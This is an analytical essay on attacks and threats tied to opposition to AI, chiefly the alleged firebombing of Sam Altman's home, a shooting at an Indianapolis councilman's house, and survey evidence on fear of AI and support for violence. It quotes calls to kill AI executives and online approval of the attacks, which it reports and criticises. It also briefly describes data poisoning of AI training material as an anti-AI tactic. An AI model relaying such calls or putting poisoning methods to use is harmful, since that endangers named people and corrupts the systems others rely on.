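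It also doesn't establish that Thompson was guilty of murder. Engels was accusing a whole society, which makes his term an odd basis for killing one man. No budget covers everything, so every health system refuses to pay for some treatments, including public ones like Britain's National Health Service. A refusal isn't murder just because the patient later dies. An accuser would have to show that Thompson caused refusals he knew were wrongful. Legislators who write the rules and hospitals that set the prices share responsibility for who gets treated. A defender of the accusation can fairly reply that shared blame doesn't excuse the man at the top. That may justify suing him or making such conduct a crime, but it falls far short of justifying shooting him.

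Thompson also had no chance to answer the accusation, whereas Mangione has had lawyers and two judges, one of whom dismissed the charge that could have led to his execution. A court would probably never have tried Thompson for murder, as Mangione's defenders might point out, but other legal routes were open. The families of two dead patients had sued UnitedHealth in 2023, accusing it of using a faulty algorithm to refuse care.

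Landesman's claim that Mangione was trying to save lives is weaker still. The law lets people use force to protect someone from an attack when lesser measures would not stop it. Shooting Thompson did not get any patient treated, and UnitedHealthcare had a new chief executive by the end of January 2025. The day after the shooting, another insurer, Anthem, dropped a plan to limit its payments for anaesthesia. Some supporters point to this, but doctors had been criticising the plan for weeks, so it is hard to give Mangione the credit.

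The principle that anyone may kill a person whose lawful decisions they believe will cause many deaths would also justify killing tobacco and oil executives, and politicians who vote to cut health spending. Scott Roeder, who murdered the Kansas abortion doctor George Tiller in 2009, believed that he was saving children. Most people who cheer for Mangione would be appalled by Roeder, but he could have made the same argument with more confidence, since he had no doubt about who was performing the abortions. Even if defenders limited the principle to cases where the harm is certain and the law has failed, the killer would still decide whether a case qualified, and Roeder would have said that his did.

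### From a name to a verb

Mangione's story spread easily because it is simple. An unknown man with a bad back killed the head of a company in an industry that millions of people resent, and left three words that summed up the complaint. *Killing With Applause* (2024), published 16 days after the shooting by NCRI, a research group that studies online extremism, describes memes that made him a hero and warns that they encouraged further attacks on corporate figures. NCRI also found that people who used more social media were more likely to think his actions at least somewhat justified. That could be partly because young people use more of it and were more sympathetic anyway. As evidence of copycats, NCRI cites the stabbing of a corporate leader at Anderson Express on 17 December 2024. The timing suggests a link, but the suspect was a newly hired employee, and employees attacked their bosses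 long before Mangione.

By 2026 Mangione's name had become a verb. The man accused of firebombing Altman's home had earlier discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast, according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, and evidently expected them to know what it meant. After the attack, someone on X called the accused man and Mangione "heroes". Two examples can't show how common such talk is, but they do show that people now use Mangione's name outside the context of health insurance. The verb specifies the target, the head of a company that the speaker blames for some great harm, but not the harm itself, so someone who fears AI can use it without caring about insurance claims. It also suits AI companies unusually well because the public knows some of their chief executives by name, which was not true of Thompson.

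*Cops Warn CEO Bodyguards That Luigi Mangione Fever Could Spark Class War* (Stellmacher and Hurowitz, 2026) describes a bulletin that a New Jersey police intelligence centre wrote for corporate security teams in January 2026. The centre warned that continuing "online glorification" of Thompson's murder raised the risk of an attack by someone acting alone. It also observed that people increasingly blame wealthy executives for the problems of the middle and lower classes.

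Michael German, a former FBI agent and longtime critic of such centres, told Stellmacher and Hurowitz that the bulletin treats this complaint as an extremist view instead of a problem the state has some responsibility to fix. The phrase "class war" comes from the headline. The warning about people who celebrate a murder and call for more seems reasonable, but German is right about the complaint. Most adults in NORC's survey put some of the blame for Thompson's death on insurers, and such a common opinion doesn't help identify the few people who might attack someone.

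## Which attacks and threats have been tied to opposition to AI?

The two attacks with the clearest connection to AI happened four days apart in April 2026, and neither injured anyone. In the first, someone shot at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councilman who had backed a data centre. The second was the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Reporters and researchers often mention other incidents alongside these, from sabotaged power cables to a series of killings that began in 2022, but some of them have little to do with AI.

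| Date | Act | Harm | Stated motive | Link to AI safety groups | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 to 2025 | Killings linked to the "Zizians" in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont | Six dead, two of them from the group | None about AI | Some had moved in nearby circles, then broke with them | Prosecutors have charged several associates |
| November 2025 | Sam Kirchner's reported threat to murder people at OpenAI | Staff sheltered in place | None published; he wanted a ban on AGI | Co-founded Stop AI | Still missing in April 2026 |
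| January 2026 | Arson on power cables in Berlin | Thousands without electricity | Hostility to the technological system | None reported | Attributed to the Vulkangruppe |
| Around the start of April 2026 | Alleged terrorist plans in Rome | None | Kaczynski's ideas | None reported | Police detained one suspect |
| 6 April 2026 | Shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis | Damage to the house | "NO DATA CENTERS" | None reported | No arrest reported by 24 October |
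| 6 April 2026 | Sabotage of electrical facilities near Bourges, France | Power cut at arms factories | Anarchist | None reported | Attributed to an anarchist cell |
| 10 April 2026 | Firebombing of Sam Altman's home, then threats at OpenAI | Burnt gate, damaged doors | Fear of extinction from AI | Accused man posted in the forums of PauseAI and Stop AI | Daniel Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty |
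| 12 April 2026 | Suspected gunshot near Altman's home | None reported | None established | None reported | Police arrested two people |
| 2026 | Alleged plot against a White House fight night | None | Anti-government; one suspect's group also worried about data centres | None reported | Allegations in an affidavit |
| To early September 2026 | Destruction of licence-plate cameras across the US | More than 240 cameras | Varied or unknown | None reported | Many separate incidents |

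### The shooting in Indianapolis

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at Gibson's front door while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The shooter left the note about data centres under the doormat, according to *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

Five days earlier, the city's Metropolitan Development Commission had approved the rezoning needed for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Residents had opposed the project because of concerns about pollution and its use of water and electricity. Police called the shooting a targeted attack, and the FBI joined the investigation. There was no record of an arrest when Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) described the case on 24 October.

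The note contains a demand but no reason for it. The writer might have worried about the local water supply, hated AI, or both, and nobody can be sure which until police identify the shooter. The timing suggests that the local dispute mattered most. Someone whose main fear was superintelligence would have had little reason to target a city councilman over a single $500 million site, which is small in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

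Gibson's elected office also makes this attack easier to classify than one on a chief executive. The shooter apparently wanted to stop a building project that needed a public body's permission, and shot at the home of an official who supported it. If so, the attack was an attempt to influence government by force, which is close to the core of both the British and American definitions of terrorism.

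### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at Altman's home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April, set fire to an exterior gate and ran away. Less than an hour later, they say, he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there. In the days that followed, officials did not say whether Altman had been at home.

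Moreno-Gama came from Spring, a suburb of Houston. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* reports that he worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college.

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. These charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report reprinted by Newsmax. Including lesser offences, he faces about a dozen state charges. Federal prosecutors added one count of damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years, and one of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm, so the second charge doesn't imply that he had a gun. He pleaded not guilty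 in state court on 5 May, according to ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026), and he has also denied the federal explosives charges.

Police say he was carrying a document he had written, titled *Your Last Warning*. It argued for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses, according to Exame. Court filings say his writings called AI a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". He also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example".

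If the document is Moreno-Gama's and prosecutors have quoted it fairly, that last remark suggests he wanted the attack to recruit imitators. Kaczynski said he had killed to get a hearing for his ideas, and Mangione hoped the public would judge his victim differently from Kaczynski's victims. An attack meant to recruit imitators could partly succeed even if it only burnt a gate.

It is less clear that the attack meets the American definition of terrorism. Newsmax quotes the US attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying that prosecutors "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". The full sentence, quoted in Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026), says they will do so if the evidence shows that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. The reported threats were against executives and investors, so a prosecutor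 might struggle to prove that motive, though neither federal charge requires it.

### What he wrote and said before the attack

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI has an interest in making his involvement look small, but lying about the count would be foolish because investigators can check it. He also used Stop AI's public forum. Discord banned him after his arrest.

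Moreno-Gama was more explicit on a podcast months before the attack, when he suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes this as a fairly open call for violence against them and repeats reports that Mangione inspired him. The podcast remark supports those reports, since it shows that he already thought of Mangione's act as something other people could do to the heads of technology companies. It doesn't show that he needed Mangione's example to turn to violence. On the evidence so far, he seems to have attacked because he feared extinction, and to have chosen his victim at least partly because of Mangione.

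Police have also looked for a possible accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, because she could have made it without knowing why he was in San Francisco. But if she did know, the usual description of him as a lone attacker would be wrong.

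### His lawyers' account

After Moreno-Gama's first court appearance on 14 April, his public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been in "an acute mental health crisis", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She called the case "a property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of inflating the charges to please a billionaire. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and that they had been trying to get him treatment for recent mental health problems. Jenkins replied that her office would have brought the same charges whoever the victim was, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* and The Indian Express.

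Attempted murder depends on what the attacker intended, so a person who only burns a gate can still be guilty of it, even though Ward is right that the physical damage was minor. Prosecutors can point to the document and to the alleged threat at OpenAI's headquarters as evidence of intent. They may find it harder to prove the count involving the security guard, since the threats in the document were against executives and investors.

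Ward's team also says that he is autistic, but that explains very little, because autism isn't a form of psychosis and most autistic people never attack anyone. Psychosis would matter more, and at a hearing on 8 July Ward said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated. The court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, a Californian procedure that lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment and dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. The defence was not asking for diversion at that stage, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

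Prosecutors stress that he planned the attack. He had travelled from Texas and checked into a hotel four days beforehand. This is evidence against a sudden breakdown but doesn't rule out psychosis, since people with delusions can still make plans. His beliefs about AI would still be relevant if he was psychotic. As with Kaczynski, illness might help explain why he became violent, while his ideas explain whom he chose to attack.

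The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial. In late October, Exame still described Moreno-Gama as accused and reported that he had pleaded not guilty.

### Incidents with a weaker connection to AI

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a suspected gunshot near Altman's house. This shouldn't count as an attack over AI until there is evidence of a motive. The date and place naturally raise suspicion of a copycat, but they don't establish why anyone fired.

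The motives in the European cases are clearer, but AI is only part of them. Lubrano groups these cases under anti-technology extremism. He explains that people who hold such views usually see technology as one "mega-machine" of interdependent parts, and that AI has become its most powerful symbol. In his account, they attack either individuals who represent technology or the infrastructure that keeps it running. The Berlin arson was an attack on infrastructure, in which the Vulkangruppe, which had earlier sabotaged Tesla, burnt power cables. Data centres need electricity, as does almost everything else in a city, and the fire left thousands of people without it.

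The sabotage near Bourges happened on the same night as the Indianapolis shooting. It cut power to arms factories, so opposition to war is at least as likely a motive as opposition to technology. A few days earlier, police in Rome detained a man for allegedly planning terrorist acts under Kaczynski's influence. Lubrano describes him as an anarcho-primitivist, an anarchist who wants to abandon industrial civilisation, and reports that he allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. That is a large audience, though many people follow such pages out of curiosity or for the jokes.

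One way to sort these cases is by whether stopping AI development would have removed the attacker's motive. On the prosecution's account, it would have removed Moreno-Gama's. It probably would have done the same for the person who shot at Gibson's house, as long as nobody built the data centre. A follower of Kaczynski would still have a motive, because cars, factories and power stations would still exist.

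The same question helps with American cases in which AI was one of several grievances. The alleged plot against the White House fight night seems to have come mainly from hostility to the government, with data centres a lesser concern. AlterNet reports that the people who attacked a mosque in San Diego complained about "AI slop" (low-quality text and images made with AI). Stopping AI would not have removed their reason for targeting Muslims.

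Vandals had also destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's cameras in the United States by early September 2026. The cameras use AI to read licence plates, but the people who smash them may object to police surveillance whether or not it uses AI. This is by far the most common kind of attack in the table, and the least threatening to life.

Some extremists have taken up AI as a recruiting topic. In Michigan and Texas, members of white supremacist organisations have put up banners and stickers that combine criticism of data centres with antisemitic messages. Opposition to data centres is popular in many places, which gives these groups an obvious reason to associate themselves with it. Residents who oppose the same data centres aren't antisemites just because they share a complaint with these groups.

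### The Zizian killings

The deadliest events that commentators connect with fear of AI are the killings linked to the Zizians, a small group named after the blogger Ziz LaSota. LaSota and several associates had spent time in the rationalist community, a network based mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members try to improve how they reason. Many rationalists worry about existential risk from AI, and some of the best-known AI safety organisations grew out of the community. The Zizians fell out with the community, and in November 2019 police arrested four of them after a masked protest at a rural venue where the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops for rationalists, was holding an event.

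The violence began three years later, in November 2022, when tenants in Vallejo, California, allegedly stabbed their landlord, Curtis Lind, who was trying to evict them over unpaid rent. Lind lost an eye and shot one of them dead. That New Year's Eve, someone killed the parents of another of LaSota's associates at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Three days later, US Border Patrol agent David Maland died in a shoot-out in Vermont after a traffic stop of two people connected with the group, one of whom also died. Prosecutors have charged one associate with Lind's murder and another with Maland's.

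The four victims from outside the group were a landlord, an associate's parents and a border agent. No one has shown that any of them was targeted because of AI. The attacks on Lind, the landlord, can be explained by tenants fighting an eviction and someone then silencing a witness. The Vermont shooting started when officers stopped a car. The motive for the Pennsylvania killings is less clear, but nothing about the victims suggests a dispute over technology.

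The rationalist milieu may still help explain how the group reasoned. LaSota wrote about AI and feared that people who ate meat would build one that didn't care about animals. LaSota also took an extreme version of the idea that one should never give in to threats from rationalist discussions of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Someone who applies that idea to a landlord or a police officer may escalate a quarrel that most people would drop. Rationalists have good cause to ask why the group appealed to people they knew.

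The suspects' past associations may be worth studying, but they are not a motive for the killings. The Zizians' main quarrel in this field was with rationalist and AI safety organisations, which they accused of serious misconduct. They attacked no AI company. Counting these killings as violence over AI would sharply raise the number of deaths because of whom the suspects used to know.

### Two attacks without a campaign

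Researchers disagree about whether the April attacks are part of a trend. Lubrano warns against treating them as isolated. He says anti-technology violence goes back at least decades and has escalated in recent years, mostly through attacks too minor to attract attention. But he acknowledges that nobody has compiled a full global database of such attacks, and that existing databases often mislabel them. Without a reliable count, it is hard to tell whether violence has increased or more people are looking for it.

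McCabe (2026) takes a more cautious view in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, published in October by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He counts two attacks in the United States that qualify as terrorism: the Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing of Altman's home. Neither killed anyone. He found no link between the attackers, no organisation directing them and no sign that they had inspired one another.

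The dates support him on the last point. According to Maxwell, Moreno-Gama checked into his San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the day of the Indianapolis shooting, so he had probably decided to travel before he could have heard about it.

McCabe's count is low partly because he includes only attacks that were intended to kill, had a political aim and attempted to intimidate or coerce a wider audience, which excludes vandalism of cameras. Moreno-Gama's lawyers deny that he tried to murder anyone, and if a jury agreed, one of McCabe's two cases would no longer qualify. Lubrano is asking a broader question, so both could be right. Sabotage of technology might be increasing worldwide while attempts to kill people over AI remain rare.

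McCabe writes that some people in earlier political causes turned to terrorism once they decided that peaceful methods could not work. His example is the African National Congress, which opposed apartheid in South Africa. In 1960 police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation. The next year, members who had concluded that peaceful politics was no longer possible set up an armed wing and began sabotaging government targets and infrastructure.

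The comparison with AI is useful but limited, because Black South Africans could not vote and their government had outlawed their main political organisation. Americans who oppose AI can vote, sue, lobby and campaign, and residents have persuaded some councils to reject data centres. McCabe recognises this, and thinks parties and civil groups may reduce the appeal of violence by taking up people's concerns about AI. But the belief that peaceful methods have failed can spread even where they haven't. The Indianapolis shooting fits that pattern on a small scale, since it came five days after a decision went against opponents of the data centre.

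He also describes how small groups can push their members towards violence. People may commit extreme acts to win the approval of a radical community, even one that exists only online, and others can copy the method and target of a first attack. But people who fear extinction, have lost a job or object to military drones may have too little in common to form a movement. Existing extremist groups could instead add AI to their list of enemies, as the white supremacists in Michigan and Texas have done.

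The history of opposition to technology is a mixed guide. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, broke machines because they feared for their jobs and wages. They mostly spared people, though some shot dead a Yorkshire mill owner, William Horsfall, in 1812. Cold War campaigners against nuclear weapons and nuclear power feared a catastrophe as large as the one AI safety campaigners fear. They stayed mostly peaceful, though some destroyed property. The antinuclear movements seem the closer comparison, and they show that large numbers of people can believe a technology threatens everyone's life without this leading to a campaign of killing.

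The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* agrees with McCabe that two incidents don't amount to a unified movement. McCabe would change his assessment if attackers began to coordinate or copy one another's methods, if extremist communities openly supported violence, or if more people came to believe that protest and elections could not stop AI. There are already hints of open support. According to Lubrano, some people online sympathised with the attacker after the attack on Altman's home, and one commenter suggested that "this should be a nightly occurrence". Such comments take little effort to write, and the people who post them may never do anything more. But Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote his document for this kind of audience, and a single reader acting on it would be enough for another attack.

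## Does fear of AI make people more likely to turn to violence?

Most Americans think AI could destroy humanity, according to the Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). McCabe counted two terrorist attacks over AI in the United States, and fear of extinction seems to explain only one of them. So almost everyone with this fear does nothing violent. The fear could still make violence slightly more likely, and with so many people afraid, that could produce several more attacks.

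People who say that fear of AI leads to violence may mean that fearful people approve of violence more than others do, that fear causes this approval, or that approval leads to attacks. There is some evidence that fear and approval are correlated, but very little that one causes the other. People who approve of violence hardly ever commit it.

### Fear of technology and approval of violence

GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) reports that a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among US adults. "Robust" usually means that a result held up when researchers changed details of their analysis, such as which other characteristics they adjusted for, so a robust association can still be weak.

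An association between fear of technology and approval of violence also doesn't show that one causes the other. Fear might lead people to approve of violence, or people who already approve of violence might look for a threat that justifies it. Loneliness or general distress could also increase both. Researchers can adjust only for characteristics they have measured, and they can't tell which attitude came first if they measure both at the same time.

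"Technological fear" is also much broader than AI pessimism. Chapman University surveyed 1,221 US adults in April 2026 and found that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, and 49.7% of it harming the economy, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. People can have either fear without expecting anyone to die. Even if fear of technology causes approval of violence, belief in extinction might have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

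Fear of social change may matter more than fear of technology itself. The political scientist James Piazza surveyed 1,393 Americans in December 2022 and found that people who feared social change were more supportive of political violence, according to PsyPost's *Fear of social change and political illiberalism*. AI is one of the biggest social changes people now expect, so some of what looks like fear of technology could be fear of change.

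### Why surveys overstate support for violence

In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues identified two problems with these surveys. Some respondents pick answers at random because they aren't paying attention, which can look like support when several of the options count as support. Vague questions also let people imagine anything from a shove at a protest to an assassination. When the researchers described specific crimes and accounted for inattention, their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier research.

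Inattentive respondents also made the links between support for violence and other characteristics look about four times as strong as they were. The same thing could happen in a survey about technology. Respondents who agree with every statement will say both that they fear technology and that violence is justified, which will make the two seem connected.

The Skeptic Research Center's *Support for Political Violence Among Americans* shows how much the wording of a survey question matters. 40% of the adults surveyed agreed that "Violence is often necessary to create social change." A person could agree with that while thinking of the American Revolution and still be horrified by an attack on a politician today.

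Far fewer people say they are willing to commit political violence themselves than say it can be justified. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* (Pear, 2026) reports a survey of 8,620 US adults that researchers at the University of California, Davis ran in May and June 2022. Between 35% and 50% of Republicans, depending on the subgroup, and about a quarter of Democrats thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. Fewer than 3% of respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for a political purpose. That could still be several million adults, far more than ever attack anyone, so even stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour.

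The Davis team collected those answers about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they give a rough baseline from before AI became a mass concern. Support for political violence has since fallen, according to a later survey summarised in *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention. Dolan (2026) reports in *Support for political violence drops across the board* that willingness to hurt people also dropped across the ideological spectrum before the 2026 midterms. Hostility to AI was spreading over the same period. If fear of AI made many more Americans approve of violence, overall support would probably have risen, but other changes in those years could easily have hidden a small effect.

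### What people do in anti-AI forums

People who join a forum to oppose AI are a better test of whether fear of AI makes violence more likely than the general public is, because they care more about AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen of the communities opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted arguments between the sides and four discussed AI in general.

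The researchers called a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. Criticism of an AI company didn't count unless it became insulting. Three of the researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, and the team used these labels to check the language model that labelled the rest. In the communities devoted to the dispute over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general communities.

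The 30.0% figure includes communities that support AI, where 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it, so it doesn't measure how hostile AI's opponents are. It doesn't measure support for violence either, because someone can regularly be rude about AI users without wanting to hurt them.

Zhang and colleagues also identified 3,312 actions against AI that members had discussed or reported taking. In the communities devoted to the dispute, more than half of these aimed to stop companies from collecting or using data to train their models. The most common method was image cloaking, in which artists subtly alter their pictures to mislead an AI model. Another 4.6% involved data poisoning, or planting false or faulty material for companies to train on. Both methods can interfere with a company's product without putting anyone in physical danger.

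Communities that directed more of their abuse at AI's supporters also discussed image cloaking and data poisoning more often. But within a single community, the people who posted about such actions were less likely than other members to post toxic content. So the most abusive members were mostly not the ones taking technical action. This may not hold for violence, which requires a willingness to hurt someone.

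The study contains little evidence about people who expect extinction. Most of its anti-AI communities focus on art, low-quality AI content or a general dislike of AI and its supporters. One community, AIDangers, contributed only 1,467 of the 64,776 posts in which the researchers measured hostility in the AI dispute.

### Radical opinions and radical acts

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that researchers should study opinion and action separately, and picture each as a pyramid. Most people are at the bottom of the opinion pyramid and don't care about the cause. The next levels are sympathisers and then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and the few at the top feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and people who break the law, to those who attack civilians.

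McCauley and Moskalenko's main point is that moving up the opinion pyramid doesn't move a person up the action pyramid, or vice versa. Emerson's polls suggest that millions of Americans find Brian Thompson's killing acceptable, but nearly all of them are at the bottom of the action pyramid. Some people become violent before they hold radical opinions. They join a violent group because a friend or lover belongs to it, or because they want excitement or revenge, and they pick up its beliefs later.

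The separation makes surveys of opinion weak evidence about attacks, but opinion still matters. If one sympathiser in a million becomes violent, doubling the number of sympathisers might double the number of attackers. The increase would probably be smaller, because people who take up a cause once most of the country agrees with it are unlikely to be as desperate or committed as those who supported it when few others did.

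### Two accounts of the grievances behind anti-technology violence

In *Beyond Misuse*, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a terrorism researcher at the Royal Military College of Canada, groups the grievances AI could create into three domains. The economic domain covers lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the burden data centres put on the areas that host them. The domain of state and institutional power covers surveillance, the use of AI in war and governments' failure to control the technology. He also puts the fear of a civilisational disaster here, because people may think existing institutions can't prevent one. The social and personal domain covers damage to communities and identities, and direct injury to individuals or people close to them.

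He argues that an "accountability gap" connects all three. A worker loses a job to an automated system, but no executive decided to remove that person. An algorithm rejects someone's benefits claim because of design choices that strangers made months earlier. The person harmed can't find anyone who made the decision, so they may direct their anger at someone visible, such as a chief executive or a councilman who voted for a data centre. He also worries about violence by insiders, including AI researchers who come to see their own work as morally wrong.

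Lubrano studies anti-technology movements in general and divides their grievances into material ones, such as unemployment and inequality; ontological ones, such as a loss of meaning or control over one's life; and existential ones, in which people see technology as a threat to humanity or nature itself. He finds anti-technology ideas in three violent currents. Insurrectionary anarchists fear that technology is turning society into a prison. Eco-extremists believe they are fighting on behalf of nature. Eco-fascists believe that technology has weakened a people's bond with its land, and they want to restore that bond through a strict hierarchy that excludes outsiders.

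According to ICCT, all three share an apocalyptic outlook because they expect an upheaval that will replace the present order with a new one. AI pessimists also expect a catastrophe, but they don't expect anything good to follow it, and most of them want to preserve the present order long enough to prevent it.

Veilleux-Lepage doubts that violence over AI will stay within Lubrano's three currents and expects much of it to come from people outside any movement. Moreno-Gama, who had no reported connection to any of the three, fits that expectation. Abrams goes further and argues that AI is already producing its own extremist worldview, which seems a lot to conclude from two attacks. Veilleux-Lepage is more careful and presents his framework as a theory that nobody has yet tested against a representative set of cases. Because his framework covers nearly every complaint about AI, it can fit almost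 any attacker, so it is more useful for noticing possible motives than for predicting who will act.

### Urgency and the loss of peaceful options

Urgency is the mechanism most closely tied to fear of extinction. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who sense a looming apocalypse may tolerate more risk, and so be more willing to support or commit extreme acts. For example, a person who expects everyone to die within five years has less to lose from a long prison sentence and less reason to wait for the next election.

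But Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them attack anyone. Many presumably expect God to bring about the end, so they don't think it is their job to prevent it. AI pessimists usually think people can still avert the disaster, so they may feel more pressure to act. Others feel urgency too. Scott Roeder, who murdered an abortion doctor, believed that children were dying every week. Belief in extinction adds a deadline, after which no further effort would help.

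Any strong grievance can turn violent when people believe that peaceful means have failed, but the evidence for this is mixed. A survey in four European countries found that people who felt society shut out their group were more supportive of political violence. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that one kind of alienation strengthened this link and another weakened it. Piazza's American survey found no link between distrust of institutions and support for violence. People who have given up on politics may stop paying attention to it rather than support violence.

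People who expect extinction soon can see peaceful means as useless even when they are working. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come soon enough for someone worried about unemployment in the 2040s, but too late for someone who expects extinction by 2030. This seems the most plausible way for belief in extinction to increase the risk of violence. The effect depends less on how likely a person thinks extinction is than on how soon they expect it.

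### Someone to blame

Angry people need a target before they can attack. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) describes a survey that asked Americans to name the person doing the most harm to the country. Many supported aggression, or even violence, against the person they named. The question encouraged them to blame an individual, but political arguments often do that too.

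When AI threatens jobs or benefits, the accountability gap makes it hard to know whom to blame. It is easier to identify people to blame for the risk of extinction, because only a few companies are building the most advanced systems, and their chief executives are famous and have talked publicly about the danger. Someone who believes those executives are about to kill everyone has obvious targets. Moreno-Gama's alleged document moved directly from extinction to a list of names.

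Belief in extinction might also direct blame away from individuals. Many AI pessimists blame a race between companies, in which no executive could make the world safe by stopping alone. Luccioni and LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) that "AI" is a label for many different technologies, and that people who treat it as a single autonomous force lose sight of the companies and people responsible for it. If they are right, someone who fears a rogue machine might be less angry with Altman than someone who thinks he has made bad business decisions.

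Luccioni and LaCroix also describe the fear as a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the actual harm. That description assumes the danger of extinction is exaggerated, which AI pessimists dispute. But the two writers' examples do show how vague a target "AI" is, since almost any building with computers in it could be attacked. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals who damaged an AI research institute in Montreal left graffiti about burning data centres.

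### Isolation and mental illness

Isolation seems to make violence more appealing, whatever the cause. *Radicalization in Context*, which compares attitudes in more than 50 countries, finds that people who felt socially connected and in control of their lives were less likely to justify terrorism, though the patterns varied between countries. At an event hosted by George Washington University, Veilleux-Lepage said that the prospect of unemployment and executives' talk of inevitable change together leave some people feeling isolated and desperate (The National, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, 2026).

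Belief that AI will cause human extinction could isolate someone whose family doesn't take it seriously, or who stops planning for the future. It could also connect people by giving them a cause and colleagues who share it. The Lowy Institute argues that PauseAI and Stop AI don't necessarily lead people towards radicalisation. A volunteer who spends Saturdays collecting signatures has company and something peaceful to do. Moreno-Gama had access to both groups' forums, but he posted too rarely in PauseAI's to get much social contact from it.

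A related explanation is a lack of meaning. *People who think the world lacks meaning* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which people who saw the world as meaningless were more likely to support political violence, and simple exercises in finding everyday meaning seemed to weaken violent intentions. This fits Lubrano's ontological grievances, since people who think AI has made their work pointless may lack a purpose. It fits fear of extinction less well, because people who believe they are helping to save humanity have a strong sense of purpose.

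Mental illness is more common among terrorists who act alone than among members of terrorist groups. In a 2015 study of 119 lone attackers, Emily Corner and Paul Gill found that about a third had a history of mental illness, compared with fewer than 1 in 20 of the group members. Groups may reject recruits who seem unstable, which would explain part of the difference. Most of the lone attackers had no known mental illness, and the great majority of people with a mental illness are not violent.

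People with delusions often build them from whatever those around them are worried about, and many people now worry about AI. If Moreno-Gama had psychosis, as his lawyer says, widespread talk of extinction could have shaped his delusions without making him ill, and in another decade he might have feared something else.

McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that lone attackers tend to fit one of two profiles. Some are isolated, mentally disordered people with a grievance. Others feel other people's suffering so strongly that they think they have a duty to act. The first kind can attach themselves to any cause. The second kind is more of a concern when people believe AI will cause human extinction, because they would see acting as a way to protect everyone they love.

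### Evidence that would separate the explanations

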